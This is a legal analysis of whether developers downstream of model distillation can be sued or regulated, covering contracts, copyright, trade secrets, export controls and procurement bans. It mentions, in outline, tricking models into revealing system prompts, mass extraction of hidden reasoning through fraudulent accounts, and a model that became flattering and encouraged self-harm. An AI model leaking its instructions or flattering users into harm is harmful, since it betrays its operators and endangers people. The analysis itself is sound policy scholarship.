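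Even supporters of the clause accepted that it would not bind someone who distilled the model through an API or from published answers without accepting the licence. They also expected proof to be expensive, a reasonable worry because tests can easily identify the wrong model as the teacher.

The draft's wording is narrower still, because it covers only models created "by You", alone or jointly with others. Suppose Birch publishes its model under this licence. If Cedar downloads and distills the model, Cedar has to share its own model on the same terms. If Cedar instead posts the Birch model's answers online and Dogwood trains on them, Dogwood has no such duty. Alder gains nothing in either case, because the duty is owed to Birch.

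### How strong is the promise itself?

Alder's ban may be weak even against Birch. Henderson and Lemley think that, of all the terms AI companies use, restrictions on competition are among the least likely to survive in court. One reason is that federal copyright law may displace contracts that create copyright-like control over material nobody owns. They give three others:

- Courts are more suspicious of a company that offers access on condition that the customer won't compete than of one that simply refuses a customer. In 2024 a court refused to dismiss a complaint that LinkedIn had given better access to its programming interfaces to companies that signed non-competition agreements.
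- Damages are hard to establish. A company that claims no ownership of its model's answers has to show what it lost when someone used them.
- AI companies trained their own models on text they collected from other people's websites, sometimes perhaps against those sites' terms. A closed developer that won a case for strict enforcement could see the same rule applied to itself.

Damages are harder to calculate than they look, because Alder would have to separate the value of its answers from the value of Birch's own engineering and of the other models Birch learned from.

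Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025 that no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over these terms, although some had suspended accounts. They believe that bans on competition are bad policy, so their predictions may be somewhat optimistic. US courts generally enforce website terms, and some federal appeals courts rarely let copyright law override a contract. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) discusses reforms that would void problematic terms outright, which suggests that existing law does not reliably do so.

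OpenAI can also go straight to court to stop abuse of its services. Its terms send most disputes with individual users to arbitration, but make an exception for injunctions against such abuse. An injunction could stop Birch from collecting more answers, but it could not bring back a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

### Could Alder sue Cedar for interference?

The law does offer one way around the rule that contracts bind only their parties. Someone who deliberately causes another person to break a contract can be liable for interfering with it. Under California law, which OpenAI's terms adopt, Alder would have to prove five things:

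1. Alder had a valid contract with Birch.
2. Cedar knew about the contract.
3. Cedar acted in order to make Birch break or disrupt it, or knew that this was practically certain to result.
4. Birch did break it, or the contract was disrupted.
5. Alder suffered a loss as a result.

Suppose Birch collects answers from Alder's model in March, breaking its contract with Alder, and publishes a model trained on them in May. Cedar downloads Birch's model in June, and in July a newspaper reveals what Birch did. If Cedar keeps using the model, it now does so knowing about the contract, but it can't have caused a breach that happened in March.

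In August, Cedar pays Birch to collect answers from Alder's newest model and train an improved version. This time Cedar knows about the ban and is paying Birch to break it, so Alder has a much better claim. In an intermediate case, Cedar might buy only technical support from Birch while knowing that the distillation continues. A court would then have to decide whether Cedar's purchase helped cause the breaches or whether Birch would have committed them anyway.

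Anthropic's February post and the agencies' September advisory make it harder for anyone building on the accused companies' models to claim they didn't know about the alleged distillation. But a disputed accusation doesn't establish knowledge, and knowledge alone isn't enough to make a developer liable. For the ordinary downstream developer, who downloads a finished model from a stranger, the better defence is that any breach of the terms happened before the download.

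Existing cases don't favour Alder either. In 2024 a federal court in California rejected claims, including one for interference, that the social media company X had brought against Bright Data for scraping public posts. Unlike Cedar, Bright Data had collected the material itself, but Henderson and Lemley expect similar claims over AI output to fail.

The table sets out the contracts in the chain, including the less usual arrangements.

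| Who | Which contract binds them | Who could sue |
|---|---|---|
| Birch, using its own accounts | Alder's terms of service | Alder |
| A reseller that queries Alder's model for Birch | Alder's terms of service | Alder |
| Birch, buying answers only through a reseller | The reseller's terms; Alder's too if the reseller acted as Birch's agent | The reseller; possibly Alder |
| A customer who posts Alder's answers online | Alder's terms, which usually allow sharing | Alder, if the customer was knowingly helping a competitor |
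| Cedar, building on Birch's weights | Birch's licence | Birch |
| Cedar, training on a public file of Alder's answers | The file's licence, if Cedar accepted one | Whoever published the file |
| Cedar, paying Birch to collect more of Alder's answers | Its agreement with Birch | Birch for breach of that agreement; Alder for interference |
| Cedar, using its own account with Alder | Alder's terms, for what Cedar does with that account | Alder |
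| Dogwood, distilling Cedar's model | Cedar's licence or terms of service | Cedar |

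## Can copyright or trade-secret law reach downstream users?

Copyright and trade-secret law can bind people who never agreed to any terms. Someone who copies a protected work infringes even without knowing who owns it, and US trade-secret law can apply to people who get a secret from someone who took it improperly. If Alder had either kind of right in what Birch took from Alder's closed model, it might be able to sue Cedar, which only downloaded Birch's weights. Alder would have to show that it has such a right and, for a trade secret, that the right survived Birch's publication of the weights.

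### Who owns a model's answers?

In the United States, probably nobody owns the copyright in purely AI-generated material. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that copyright does not protect such material, and that writing prompts does not normally give a person enough control over the result to become its author. People can still own the copyright in what they add by editing or arranging the output.

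Courts have upheld the rule that an author must be human. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture and named his AI system as its author. The Copyright Office refused, a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Thaler had told the Office that no human contributed to the picture, so the case did not settle how much human work is enough. Alder would struggle to show authorship even under a generous test, because its engineers shaped the model's general style but did not choose the words of any particular answer.

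British law is more favourable to Alder. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, when a computer generates a work with no human author, whoever made the arrangements necessary for its creation is treated as the author. That could be the developer or the customer. In a 2006 case about a pool video game, the High Court treated the game's maker, not the player, as the author of the images on screen, which helps Alder. But it is unclear whether such works can meet the modern test of originality, and the government has consulted on abolishing the rule.

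Chinese courts have tied copyright in AI output to the user's creative input. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognized a man's copyright in an image he had made with Stable Diffusion because he had chosen and adjusted the prompts and settings. It also held that the model's developer was not the author. In 2025 a court in Jiangsu province refused protection to a user who could not show enough creative input. Under this approach, if anyone owns the answers that Birch collected, it is Birch.

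The providers' terms also weaken a copyright claim. Google does not claim ownership of what its models generate, and OpenAI and Anthropic assign their rights in outputs to the customer. But Anthropic's commercial terms make the assignment conditional on the customer's compliance, so Anthropic could argue that a distiller who broke the terms never received the rights. That argument would help only in countries where copyright covers model outputs.

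### Is the student a copy of its teacher?

It is also uncertain whether anyone owns copyright in weights. An automatic procedure, rather than a person, sets the numbers, although a developer could argue that its choices of data and design were creative. No US court seems to have decided this. The question matters little for distillation, because Birch never has Alder's weights. Cedar does copy Birch's weights, but Birch's licence allows that.

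Alder could claim instead that Birch's model is a derivative work, which US law defines as one "based upon one or more preexisting works". Courts generally require a derivative work to incorporate some protected expression from the original, and Birch's model contains none of Alder's parameters. The Copyright Act also does not protect ideas, processes, systems or methods of operation. The Indian Express' *Is China really stealing AI from American companies?* explains that distillers try to copy a system's general behaviour, not its text word for word.

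Weights may still contain copies of particular texts, though courts disagree about whether they do. According to The Decoder's *Encyclopedia Britannica sues OpenAI for training on nearly 100,000 articles without permission*, a Munich court ruled that the weights of GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained song lyrics, which counted as reproduction under copyright law. In a case brought by Getty Images, the UK High Court held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy because its weights stored learned patterns and no actual works.

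*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that if a model contains a copy of a protected work, anyone who downloads the weights to a company server makes another copy and infringes directly. The article criticises the US Copyright Office for treating whatever the weights contain as a fixed copy without any case to support it.

This risk to Cedar comes mostly from novelists and songwriters whose work Birch's model may have memorised. Alder would have a similar claim only over text that its own staff wrote. For example, Birch might trick Alder's model into revealing its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. If Birch's model then memorised the prompt word for word, Alder could complain about that passage, but not about the model's ability to solve equations.

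If the answers did have copyright, the indirect route would not protect Cedar. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had built a legal search tool. The publisher Thomson Reuters had refused to license content from its legal database, Westlaw, to ROSS. According to The Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026), ROSS then got thousands of question-and-answer memos from a third party, which had written them using Westlaw's headnotes, the editors' short summaries of points in a judgment. The court held that training on the memos was not fair use, the US exception that allows some unlicensed copying.

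The court's reasoning would count against Cedar in two ways if it trained on Alder's answers. The court gave weight to the fact that ROSS didn't need the headnotes, since the judgments themselves were free to use, and a downstream developer can usually find another teacher model. It also weighed harm to a possible market for licensing training data. But Alder's answers lack the human authorship behind Thomson Reuters's headnotes. The Legal 500's *Third Circuit Ruling In AI Copyright Lawsuit Rejects Fair Use Defense* (2026) explains that the headnotes had copyright because human editors had decided what to say in them. The court also expressly distinguished the case from ones involving generative AI, and in 2025 two trial courts found that training language models on books was fair use, at least on the facts before them.

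### Can copyright law cancel the contract?

Alder's lack of copyright can also make its terms of service harder to enforce. The US Copyright Act overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, and courts may also find that it overrides those that conflict with its purposes.

The judge in the social media company X's case against Bright Data relied partly on this point. X has only a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts. The judge held that X could not use state law to control who copied and sold them, because that would create a private copyright system that overrode fair use and the users' own rights. Alder is in a similar position, since it owns no copyright in its model's answers but wants to control what others do with them.

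Alder can reasonably reply that its ban leaves customers free to copy and publish answers and restricts only the training of competing models, which is not one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a software licence that restricted the use of uncopyrighted data, partly because a contract binds only those who accept it. Another appeals court went the other way in 2022, rejecting the lyrics site Genius's contract claim against Google over lyrics that Genius did not own. The outcome for Alder may depend on which court hears the case.

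Alder's contract may be safer if Alder's answers fall completely outside copyright, because the express displacement rule applies only to the kind of material that copyright covers. Courts have often applied the rule to unprotected facts within a written work, but it is unsettled whether they would apply it to text with no human author.

If the ban is struck down, Cedar benefits even though it never agreed to the ban. Alder's claim that Cedar interfered with its contract with Birch requires a valid contract. A claim under the federal trade-secret statute could still go ahead, because the Copyright Act displaces only state law.

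### What could Alder keep secret?

The main US trade-secret statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA). The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) summarises a trade secret as information with economic value because others, particularly competitors, do not have it. The owner must also take reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information doesn't need a human author. In *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy*, the Rutgers law professor Hrdy (2025) suggests trade secrecy as an alternative for AI-generated inventions that neither patents nor copyright protect.

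Alder's difficulty is that it sells its model's answers to the public. It has several candidates for a secret, but most of them don't travel down the chain:

| Possible secret | How Alder guards it | What Birch gets by distilling | What Cedar gets from Birch's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's weights | Keeps them on its own servers | Nothing | Nothing |
| System prompt | Instructs the model not to reveal it | The text, if Birch can trick the model | Usually nothing |
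| Single answers | Doesn't; it sells them | The answers | Some of what they taught Birch's model |
| A very large collection of answers | Limits usage and forbids training | A large sample | Some of what the sample taught Birch's model |
| Hidden reasoning traces | Shows customers a summary or nothing | The traces, if Birch can extract them | Similar traces that Birch's model writes |
| The model's learned behaviour | Limits usage and forbids training | An approximation | An approximation of Birch's approximation |

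Hidden reasoning traces are the strongest candidate for trade-secret protection. They have value because competitors lack them and a student model learns much more from a worked solution than from a final answer. Alder also deliberately hides them. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), Anthropic alleged in September 2026 that operators linked to Alibaba had made over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July. Anthropic said they used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts and a single fixed prompt designed to extract Claude's chain of reasoning.

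That allegation also helps the defence, because a defendant would argue that if one prompt could draw out the traces millions of times, Anthropic had not guarded them properly. Hrdy thinks that information anyone can get from a model by simple prompting, without much time or cost, is quite arguably not protected by reasonable precautions. She adds that courts give great weight to passwords and other security measures, and to terms of use. Kobre & Kim's *Michael Ng featured in IAM Magazine on AI Distillation* makes the case for providers. Ng, a lawyer at the firm, argues that wide disclosure does not destroy secrecy if clear contracts and safeguards surround it, and that an express ban on distillation counts as a reasonable measure.

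Alder would still have to define its secret. It couldn't do so by listing stolen documents, because each trace didn't exist until Birch asked its question. Alder would probably have to claim the method of reasoning common to many traces. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* describes a similar theory, in which the secret is everything the model learned through its expensive training. The broader the claim, the closer it comes to claiming general competence, which even supporters of these lawsuits don't think a court would protect.

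### Does breaking the terms count as improper means?

Alder must show that it has a secret and that Birch obtained it by improper means. The DTSA defines improper means to include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy. The definition excludes reverse engineering, which means working out how a lawfully obtained product was made.

Legal Layer argues that anyone who knowingly breaches a ban on distillation loses the protection for reverse engineering. Buyers may take apart a machine they own, but an API customer never owns the model and receives answers only on stated conditions. In *Bowers v. Baystate*, a federal appeals court enforced a contract that banned reverse engineering. Using fake accounts, or routers that hide where queries come from, looks even less like honest study of a product.

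The closest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*. Compulife let the public look up life-insurance quotes for free, and its competitors hired a hacker whose program collected more than 43 million of them. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that taking enough of the quotes could amount to taking the secret database behind them, even though each quote was freely available. The defendants lost on remand, and the appeals court affirmed in 2024. Legal Layer concludes that requests that are lawful individually can become misappropriation because of their volume and method.

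IIPLA's *Policy experts urge measured response to Chinese AI model distillation practices* reports that critics distinguish distillation from *Compulife* because that case involved proprietary databases and copied code. They think a trade-secret claim over mass distillation is unlikely to succeed under current law. Legal Layer accepts that extending *Compulife* to distillation is untested. Each quote was an entry in Compulife's database, so 43 million of them reproduced a large part of it. By contrast, Alder's model has no fixed stock of answers, and 16 million answers would not contain any of its weights. Inferring how a product works by watching what it does is arguably what the statute allows.

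The critics can also point to the statute's wording, which refers to a duty to maintain *secrecy*. Alder's terms usually impose no such duty, since customers may publish the answers online. A promise not to train a competing model limits competition but doesn't require the customer to keep anything secret. Legal Layer recommends a clause that labels any breach as use by "improper means", but Alder can't change the meaning of a federal statute through its own terms. The clause would at most be evidence of what the customer understood.

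Alder has a stronger claim if Birch lied to get access. The statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means, so opening thousands of accounts under false names may qualify regardless of the contract. IIPLA's experts also regard false identities and bypassed access controls as the critical issue, and think they could lead to liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. Breaking the terms of service alone usually would not lead to liability under that act. Hrdy notes that the Supreme Court has indicated this, but that some courts in trade-secret cases have held that knowingly violating terms of use is improper by definition.

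Birch's position therefore depends on how it got access and what it took. If it used an honest account to collect ordinary answers, Alder has a contract claim and little else. If it used false names to collect them, its means were probably improper, but it may not have taken any secret. Alder's case is strongest if Birch used false names to extract reasoning that Alder had hidden.

### Has anyone sued over distillation?

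No developer seems to have sued over the distillation of a frontier model. The Indian Express wrote in September 2026 that US courts had not decided whether distillation violates the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA).

In the nearest case, OpenEvidence, which offers a medical chatbot, sued the Canadian company Pathway Medical in February 2025, alleging that Pathway had tricked the chatbot into revealing its system prompt in order to build a competitor. The claims covered trade secrets, breach of contract, unauthorised computer access and circumvention of copyright protections. Troutman Pepper Locke noted that the case raised the novel question of whether information that a model reveals when prompted can still be a trade secret.

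The court never answered that question. The defendants argued that the information was not secret because anyone could have asked for it. According to Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*, OpenEvidence responded by dropping its trade-secret and copyright claims. Its contract claims survived a further motion to dismiss. By then Doximity, which OpenEvidence had also sued, had bought Pathway, so the case continued against Doximity alone. IIPLA mentions a suit over jailbreaking, possibly this one, that settled before a court ruled on the merits.

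OpenEvidence had a better-defined secret than Alder would, since a system prompt is a specific text that people wrote. OpenEvidence gave up the claim, which is discouraging for closed developers, although a party can drop a claim for reasons unrelated to its merits. A closed developer that sued would also have to describe its secret to the court and face the defendant's questions about how the developer collected its own training data.

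### What Cedar must have known

If Alder can prove its case against Birch, trade-secret law, unlike contract law, gives it a route to people further down the chain. Under the DTSA, a person is liable for using a secret if, at the time of use, they knew or had reason to know that it came "from or through" someone who had obtained it by improper means. The word "through" can cover several intermediaries, so Dogwood, which distilled Cedar's model, isn't automatically out of reach.

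It is hard to prove that a company knew about a trade secret, as Elon Musk's xAI found when it sued OpenAI in a case about recruitment rather than distillation. xAI alleged that one of its former engineers had revealed its training techniques in a presentation while interviewing at OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on 15 June 2026. According to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* (2026), she found that each step in xAI's argument that OpenAI knew about the secrets had an innocent explanation that xAI had not ruled out. She also held that passively receiving a secret does not count as acquiring it. OpenAI then asked for more than a million dollars in legal fees.

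Cedar actively downloads Birch's model, but it is looking for a useful model and may not know that someone else's secret helped to make it. Intel was in that position in the California case *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010). Silvaco alleged that another firm had used its stolen source code to build a program, which Intel then bought and ran. The court compared Intel, which had never seen the source code, to someone who eats a pie without knowing the recipe, and held that running the program did not amount to using the secrets in it.

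If Cedar only runs Birch's model, its position is much like Intel's. Using the model as a teacher is closer to working out the recipe from the pie. Even then, Cedar would be studying a product it had lawfully obtained, under a licence that permits this, which is ordinary reverse engineering unless Cedar knows that the product came from stolen information.

### What publication does to the secret

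Information stops being a trade secret once it becomes generally known or people can readily ascertain it by proper means. In 2004 a California appeals court reversed an order barring a man from posting a program for decrypting DVDs, because by the time of the order the program had spread so widely online that the information in it was no longer secret. The court left open the possibility that a secret could survive a brief or obscure posting.

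Alder therefore has a weak trade-secret claim against Cedar whether or not Birch's model reveals the secret. If the model reveals it to anyone who runs it, the secret became public when Birch released the weights, and Alder has little left to enforce against people who came later. If the model doesn't reveal it, Cedar can hardly have learned it by using the model.

Alder can respond that publishing the weights passes on the benefit of a secret without revealing it. Software companies sell compiled programs to millions of people and still keep their source code secret, because buyers can't easily read the compiled code. A file of weights is even harder to read. This argument would help if Alder's secret were a training method that Birch had learned and used, but it helps much less if the secret is the model's behaviour or style of reasoning, since Cedar can observe both by asking a question.

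Cedar might be at greater risk if Birch had kept its weights private and licensed them to Cedar under a confidentiality agreement. Any trade secret Alder had would still be secret, and the agreement itself might give Cedar a reason to ask where the model came from. Publishing the weights weakens Alder's claim against everyone downstream but increases the damages it could seek from Birch.

### Three downstream developers

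Cedar faces the most legal risk if it commissioned the extraction. Suppose it pays Birch to open accounts under false names and collect reasoning traces from Alder's newest model. Cedar then knows where the traces came from, and nobody has published them yet. This resembles *Compulife*, in which the competitors had hired the hacker. Buying through a middleman gives Cedar no defence, although Alder must still prove that the traces were a secret. If it does, the court can award Alder's losses and Cedar's gains, and add up to twice that amount for wilful misappropriation.

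An ordinary developer who downloads a popular model from Hugging Face without any warning faces little risk, because Alder would find it very hard to prove that the developer had reason to know. Even if the model often calls itself Claude, that is too weak a sign to change this.

The ordinary developer's legal position can change, because liability under the statute depends partly on what a person knew when they used the secret. If Alder sent Cedar a letter with specific evidence, Cedar's continued use could become knowing use. Cedar could still argue that publication had ended the secrecy and that it was only running a finished product. If Cedar lost but had already built a business on the model, the judge could in exceptional circumstances order it to pay a royalty instead of ordering it to stop using the model.

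According to Exame, Anthropic says in its September report that Moonshot silently sent some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and that DeepSeek did something similar. If that is true, a developer who distilled Kimi through Moonshot's API, and not from the downloaded weights, might have trained directly on Claude's answers with no reason to know it at the time.

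Public accusations make it harder for someone who later downloads the model to plead ignorance, as they do for interference claims, but they are disputed and don't establish knowledge by themselves. An accusation of breaking terms of service doesn't show that a trade secret was involved. The weights are also usually public by the time of the download.

The same reasoning might apply to Thinking Machines, a real company. Anthropic accused Moonshot nearly five months before Inkling came out, so the accusation was public for most of the period in which Thinking Machines could have used Kimi K2.5. Even so, the company looks hard to sue, because the accusation didn't name K2.5 and Moonshot had released that model openly. A company that built on Kimi K3 after the September advisory, which names K3 as a student of Claude Fable 5, would find it harder to argue that it didn't know, though the other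 obstacles to Alder's claim would remain.

### Claims across borders

US trade-secret law applies to conduct abroad if the offender is a US citizen, permanent resident or company, or if an act that furthered the offence took place in the United States. In 2024 a federal appeals court confirmed, in *Motorola v. Hytera*, that this rule applies in civil lawsuits. The court allowed Motorola to recover profits from foreign sales because Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, had marketed the products at US trade shows.

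If Birch is a Chinese company that queried servers in the United States, it may well have committed such an act. Collecting money from it would be hard if it has no US assets, and Just Security warns that criminal indictments against people in China would be difficult to enforce. If Cedar is an American company, it is subject to both the statute and the US courts, but it has usually done the least wrong. If Cedar were a German company that downloaded Birch's model in Germany and sold its product only in Europe, the US statute would probably not cover it.

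European law would apply to the German company instead. Like the US statute, the EU Trade Secrets Directive treats reverse engineering as lawful and lets a contract restrict it. It goes further by forbidding people to sell goods that significantly benefit from an unlawfully acquired secret if they knew or should have known about the acquisition. This ban might cover a product built on Birch's model even if Cedar never learned the secret itself. It is unclear whether a downloadable model counts as "goods", and Alder would still have to prove that the secret existed and survived publication.

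Legal Layer adds that European copyright law allows commercial data mining of works that people can lawfully access, unless the owner has opted out. A distiller who used fraudulent accounts would not meet the access condition. But opting out would not help Alder if its answers have no copyright, unless it can claim the separate European database right.

Alder could also try to stop imports. The US International Trade Commission can ban imports that result from unfair competition, including the theft of trade secrets. In *TianRui v. ITC* (2011), a federal appeals court upheld a ban on Chinese railway wheels even though the misappropriation had happened in China.

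The Commission's power does not extend to downloads. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a company sent digital models of patients' teeth from Pakistan to Texas, where its partner used them to make plastic aligners. The same appeals court held that the "articles" the Commission can block are material things, not electronic transmissions. The Commission therefore cannot block a file of weights that an American developer downloads from a Chinese server. A robot or phone that arrives with Birch's model stored inside is a material thing, and Alder could ask the Commission to block it, but Alder would have to prove the same trade-secret case as in court.

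## What can a government forbid its own developers to do with published weights?

Alder can sue Cedar only for violating one of its rights, and Alder may have no right that applies. A government doesn't need such a right to outlaw products built on Birch's weights, refuse to buy them, or make Cedar register with a regulator. But it can enforce rules only against people it can find. Cedar has an office, employees and customers, so officials can contact, inspect and fine it. A hobbyist who downloaded the same weights last year may have left no trace, and can run them without contacting anyone's server.

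### Why US export rules leave published weights alone

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods, software and technology need an export licence. Its Export Administration Regulations also treat some transfers within the United States as exports, such as showing controlled technology to a foreign national.

The regulations generally don't apply to published information. According to BIS's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software counts as published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples include subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries and unlimited distribution at a conference. Guidance from Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, also lists material available to the general public online. An open-weight model that anyone can download and pass on fits this description,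 though one whose licence forbids passing on the weights probably doesn't.

If Cedar fine-tunes Birch's weights and publishes the result, the regulations don't cover that version either. They do cover a version that Cedar keeps private, but Cedar would seldom need a licence because BIS no longer has a control category for model weights.

The exclusion has exceptions. Some encryption software and some files for 3D-printing guns stay under control even after publication. The government could add an exception for powerful model weights, but the gun files show that this might achieve little. In May 2013 the State Department, which then regulated such files, told the Texas group Defense Distributed to take down its designs for a plastic pistol. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days, and copies were on file-sharing sites.

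### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States has included model weights in its export rules only once, in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS (2025) issued in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule created a control category, 4E091, for the parameters of models trained with $10^{26}$ or more operations. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that exporters needed a licence to send these weights to any destination. BIS would presume approval of applications for a list of close allies and denial for everywhere else.

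Published weights were exempt under the general exclusion for published information. A developer would therefore have needed a licence to send an unpublished model to a customer in India, but not to post the same model online for anyone to download.

The threshold was also high. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters used for each token, times the number of tokens. For Inkling's pretraining, this gives

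$$6 \times (41\times10^{9}) \times (45\times10^{12}) \approx 1.1\times10^{25}$$

That is about a ninth of the threshold. Inkling's reinforcement learning would add to the total, but unless it used several times as much computation as pretraining, the rule would not have covered the model even if Thinking Machines had kept the weights private.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, days before companies had to comply with most of it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including category 4E091. The new rule is mainly about access to advanced chips, and the BIS press release (2026) doesn't mention model weights. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS could still revise the new rule.

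### A model that one company could switch off

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

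The legal basis was uncertain. Customers of a hosted model receive answers, not weights, and BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network is not in itself an export. Commentators in Lawfare also questioned the strategy, calling it a fallacy that denying AI to rivals keeps the United States ahead. The shutdown doesn't seem to have lasted, because Fortune listed a price for Fable 5 beside that of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July.

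Still, the directive worked in the narrow sense that Anthropic obeyed it and shut off the models, which it could do because every customer reached them through its servers. If Birch were an American company and received the same directive a month after publishing its weights, it could delete its download page and close its API, but Cedar's copy would keep running.

Casper and colleagues compare two of OpenAI's models. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering and led it to encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. Casper and colleagues write that ending support can make an open model much harder to get, but there is no reliable way to stop people using and sharing existing copies.

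The government has the most leverage over an American developer before the developer publishes its weights. It never has that leverage over a Chinese developer, whose weights are already public when American companies get them.

### Refusing to buy

The simplest ban a government can impose is on its own use of a model. The US defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, from its systems, and restricts contractors from using that AI in their defence work. In early 2025, New York, Texas and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state government devices.

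These bans are enforceable because they bind only the government's own employees and suppliers. An agency can search its own computers, and a contractor that knowingly lies to the government to get paid can owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act.

The state bans were mainly a response to DeepSeek's app, which sends users' conversations to servers in China. An American cloud company can run DeepSeek's published weights without sending anything to China, so a ban on the app addresses a different risk from a ban on the model.

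Second-hand distillation makes it harder to tell which models a ban covers. A ban on AI "developed by DeepSeek" clearly covers R1, but it is less clear whether the ban covers an American company's fine-tuned version of R1. It probably doesn't cover s1.1-32B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on R1's reasoning traces. An agency that wanted to exclude such models would have to ask suppliers about teacher models as well as base models, and suppliers may not know.

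### Pressure on private companies

A ban on private use would reach much further. The Commerce Department already has the power to block transactions in information technology from foreign adversaries. In June 2024 it used this power to ban sales of software made by the Russian security company Kaspersky, and then to stop updates to existing copies. People who kept using the software faced no penalty, but antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. A model file keeps its abilities without updates, so if Cedar were cut off from Birch, it would lose only future versions. Commerce doesn't seem to have used this power against an open-weight model.

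Several other measures were under discussion in 2026. Lambert, in Interconnects, mentions a bill that had cleared a committee, a presidential order on distillation, and congressional scrutiny of American firms that build on Chinese models. Tech Policy Press reports that some officials suggested they were about to impose export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. Lawfare also reports a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions.

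| Measure aimed at users in the US | Status in December 2026 | Who would have to obey |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon ban on DeepSeek's AI | Law since December 2025 | The Pentagon and its contractors |
| New York, Texas and Virginia bans | In place since early 2025 | State employees |
| No Adversarial AI Act, which would keep AI from China and other adversaries out of all federal agencies | Before Congress since June 2025; apparently not law | Federal agencies |
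| Congressional inquiries | Under way in 2026; no binding result known | The companies questioned |
| Liability for hosting Chinese models | Proposal | Hosting platforms and cloud companies |
| General ban on private use | Officials suggested restrictions; apparently none in force | Everyone, in theory |

A congressional committee can demand documents and testimony, but it can't ban anything by itself, and it can question only the companies it knows about. Thinking Machines is easy to identify because it named Kimi K2.5 in its launch post. A company that wrote only "synthetic data" would be harder to notice, so inquiries that start from public disclosures give other developers a reason to disclose less.

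Hosting platforms are better targets because there are few of them and they are well known. If Hugging Face and the main cloud companies removed a model, most developers would probably choose another one. But anyone who already had the file could keep using it, and sites outside the United States could still offer it. A hosting rule would also need a way to decide which of the nearly two million models on Hugging Face count as Chinese. Most have no tag identifying a base model, and no standard tag identifies a teacher model.

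*Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), an article on the law-and-economics blog Truth on the Market, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has framed the case for restrictions as a matter of property, warning that "open source is not open season on American IP". The article treats the case as a trade argument instead. It argues that customers who switch from closed models to free ones have decided that the best closed models aren't worth their price, and that this is ordinary competition. That is a good answer to a complaint about cheap rivals, but a weaker one if Birch built its model by opening fraudulent accounts, because then Alder paid part of its competitor's costs.

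Lambert doubts that any bill would ban open models outright. He expects legal uncertainty instead, or paperwork that small developers can't manage. He thinks Western academics and small companies would lose most, because they have no immediate substitute for Chinese models and building one that people adopt takes more than six months. Chinese companies would probably keep distilling. Two essays in Just Security discuss restrictions on open models in general. One warns that shutting down American open-weight development would shift the rest of the world towards Chinese models. The other argues that export controls would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access but do little about misuse at home.

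If Lambert is right, vague rules would most affect the companies that a government can find. Cedar's lawyers might tell the company to avoid Birch's model even if the law probably allowed its use, while an anonymous developer would ignore the rules.

### Are weights speech?

Any US law against publishing or downloading weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code. The amendment also protects readers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it in writing. A developer could argue that a ban on downloading Birch's weights similarly restricts Americans' access to a foreign publication.

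The government's best reply is that weights are more like a machine than a pamphlet, because nobody writes them by hand or reads them, and people download them for what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. The First Amendment allows more regulation of function than of ideas. Developers can answer that a language model's function is to produce text, and that researchers do study weights to learn how a model works.

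The government could also cite *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law barring app stores and hosting companies from distributing TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. Like a hosting rule for models, that law applied to a few intermediaries and not to users. But the Court relied on the risk that China would collect data on millions of Americans. Weights that Cedar runs on its own computers send no data to China, so the government would need a different reason, such as hidden backdoors or the need to deter distillation. It has published little proof of backdoors, and deterring distillation has more to do with Alder's business than with the output or behavior of Birch's model.

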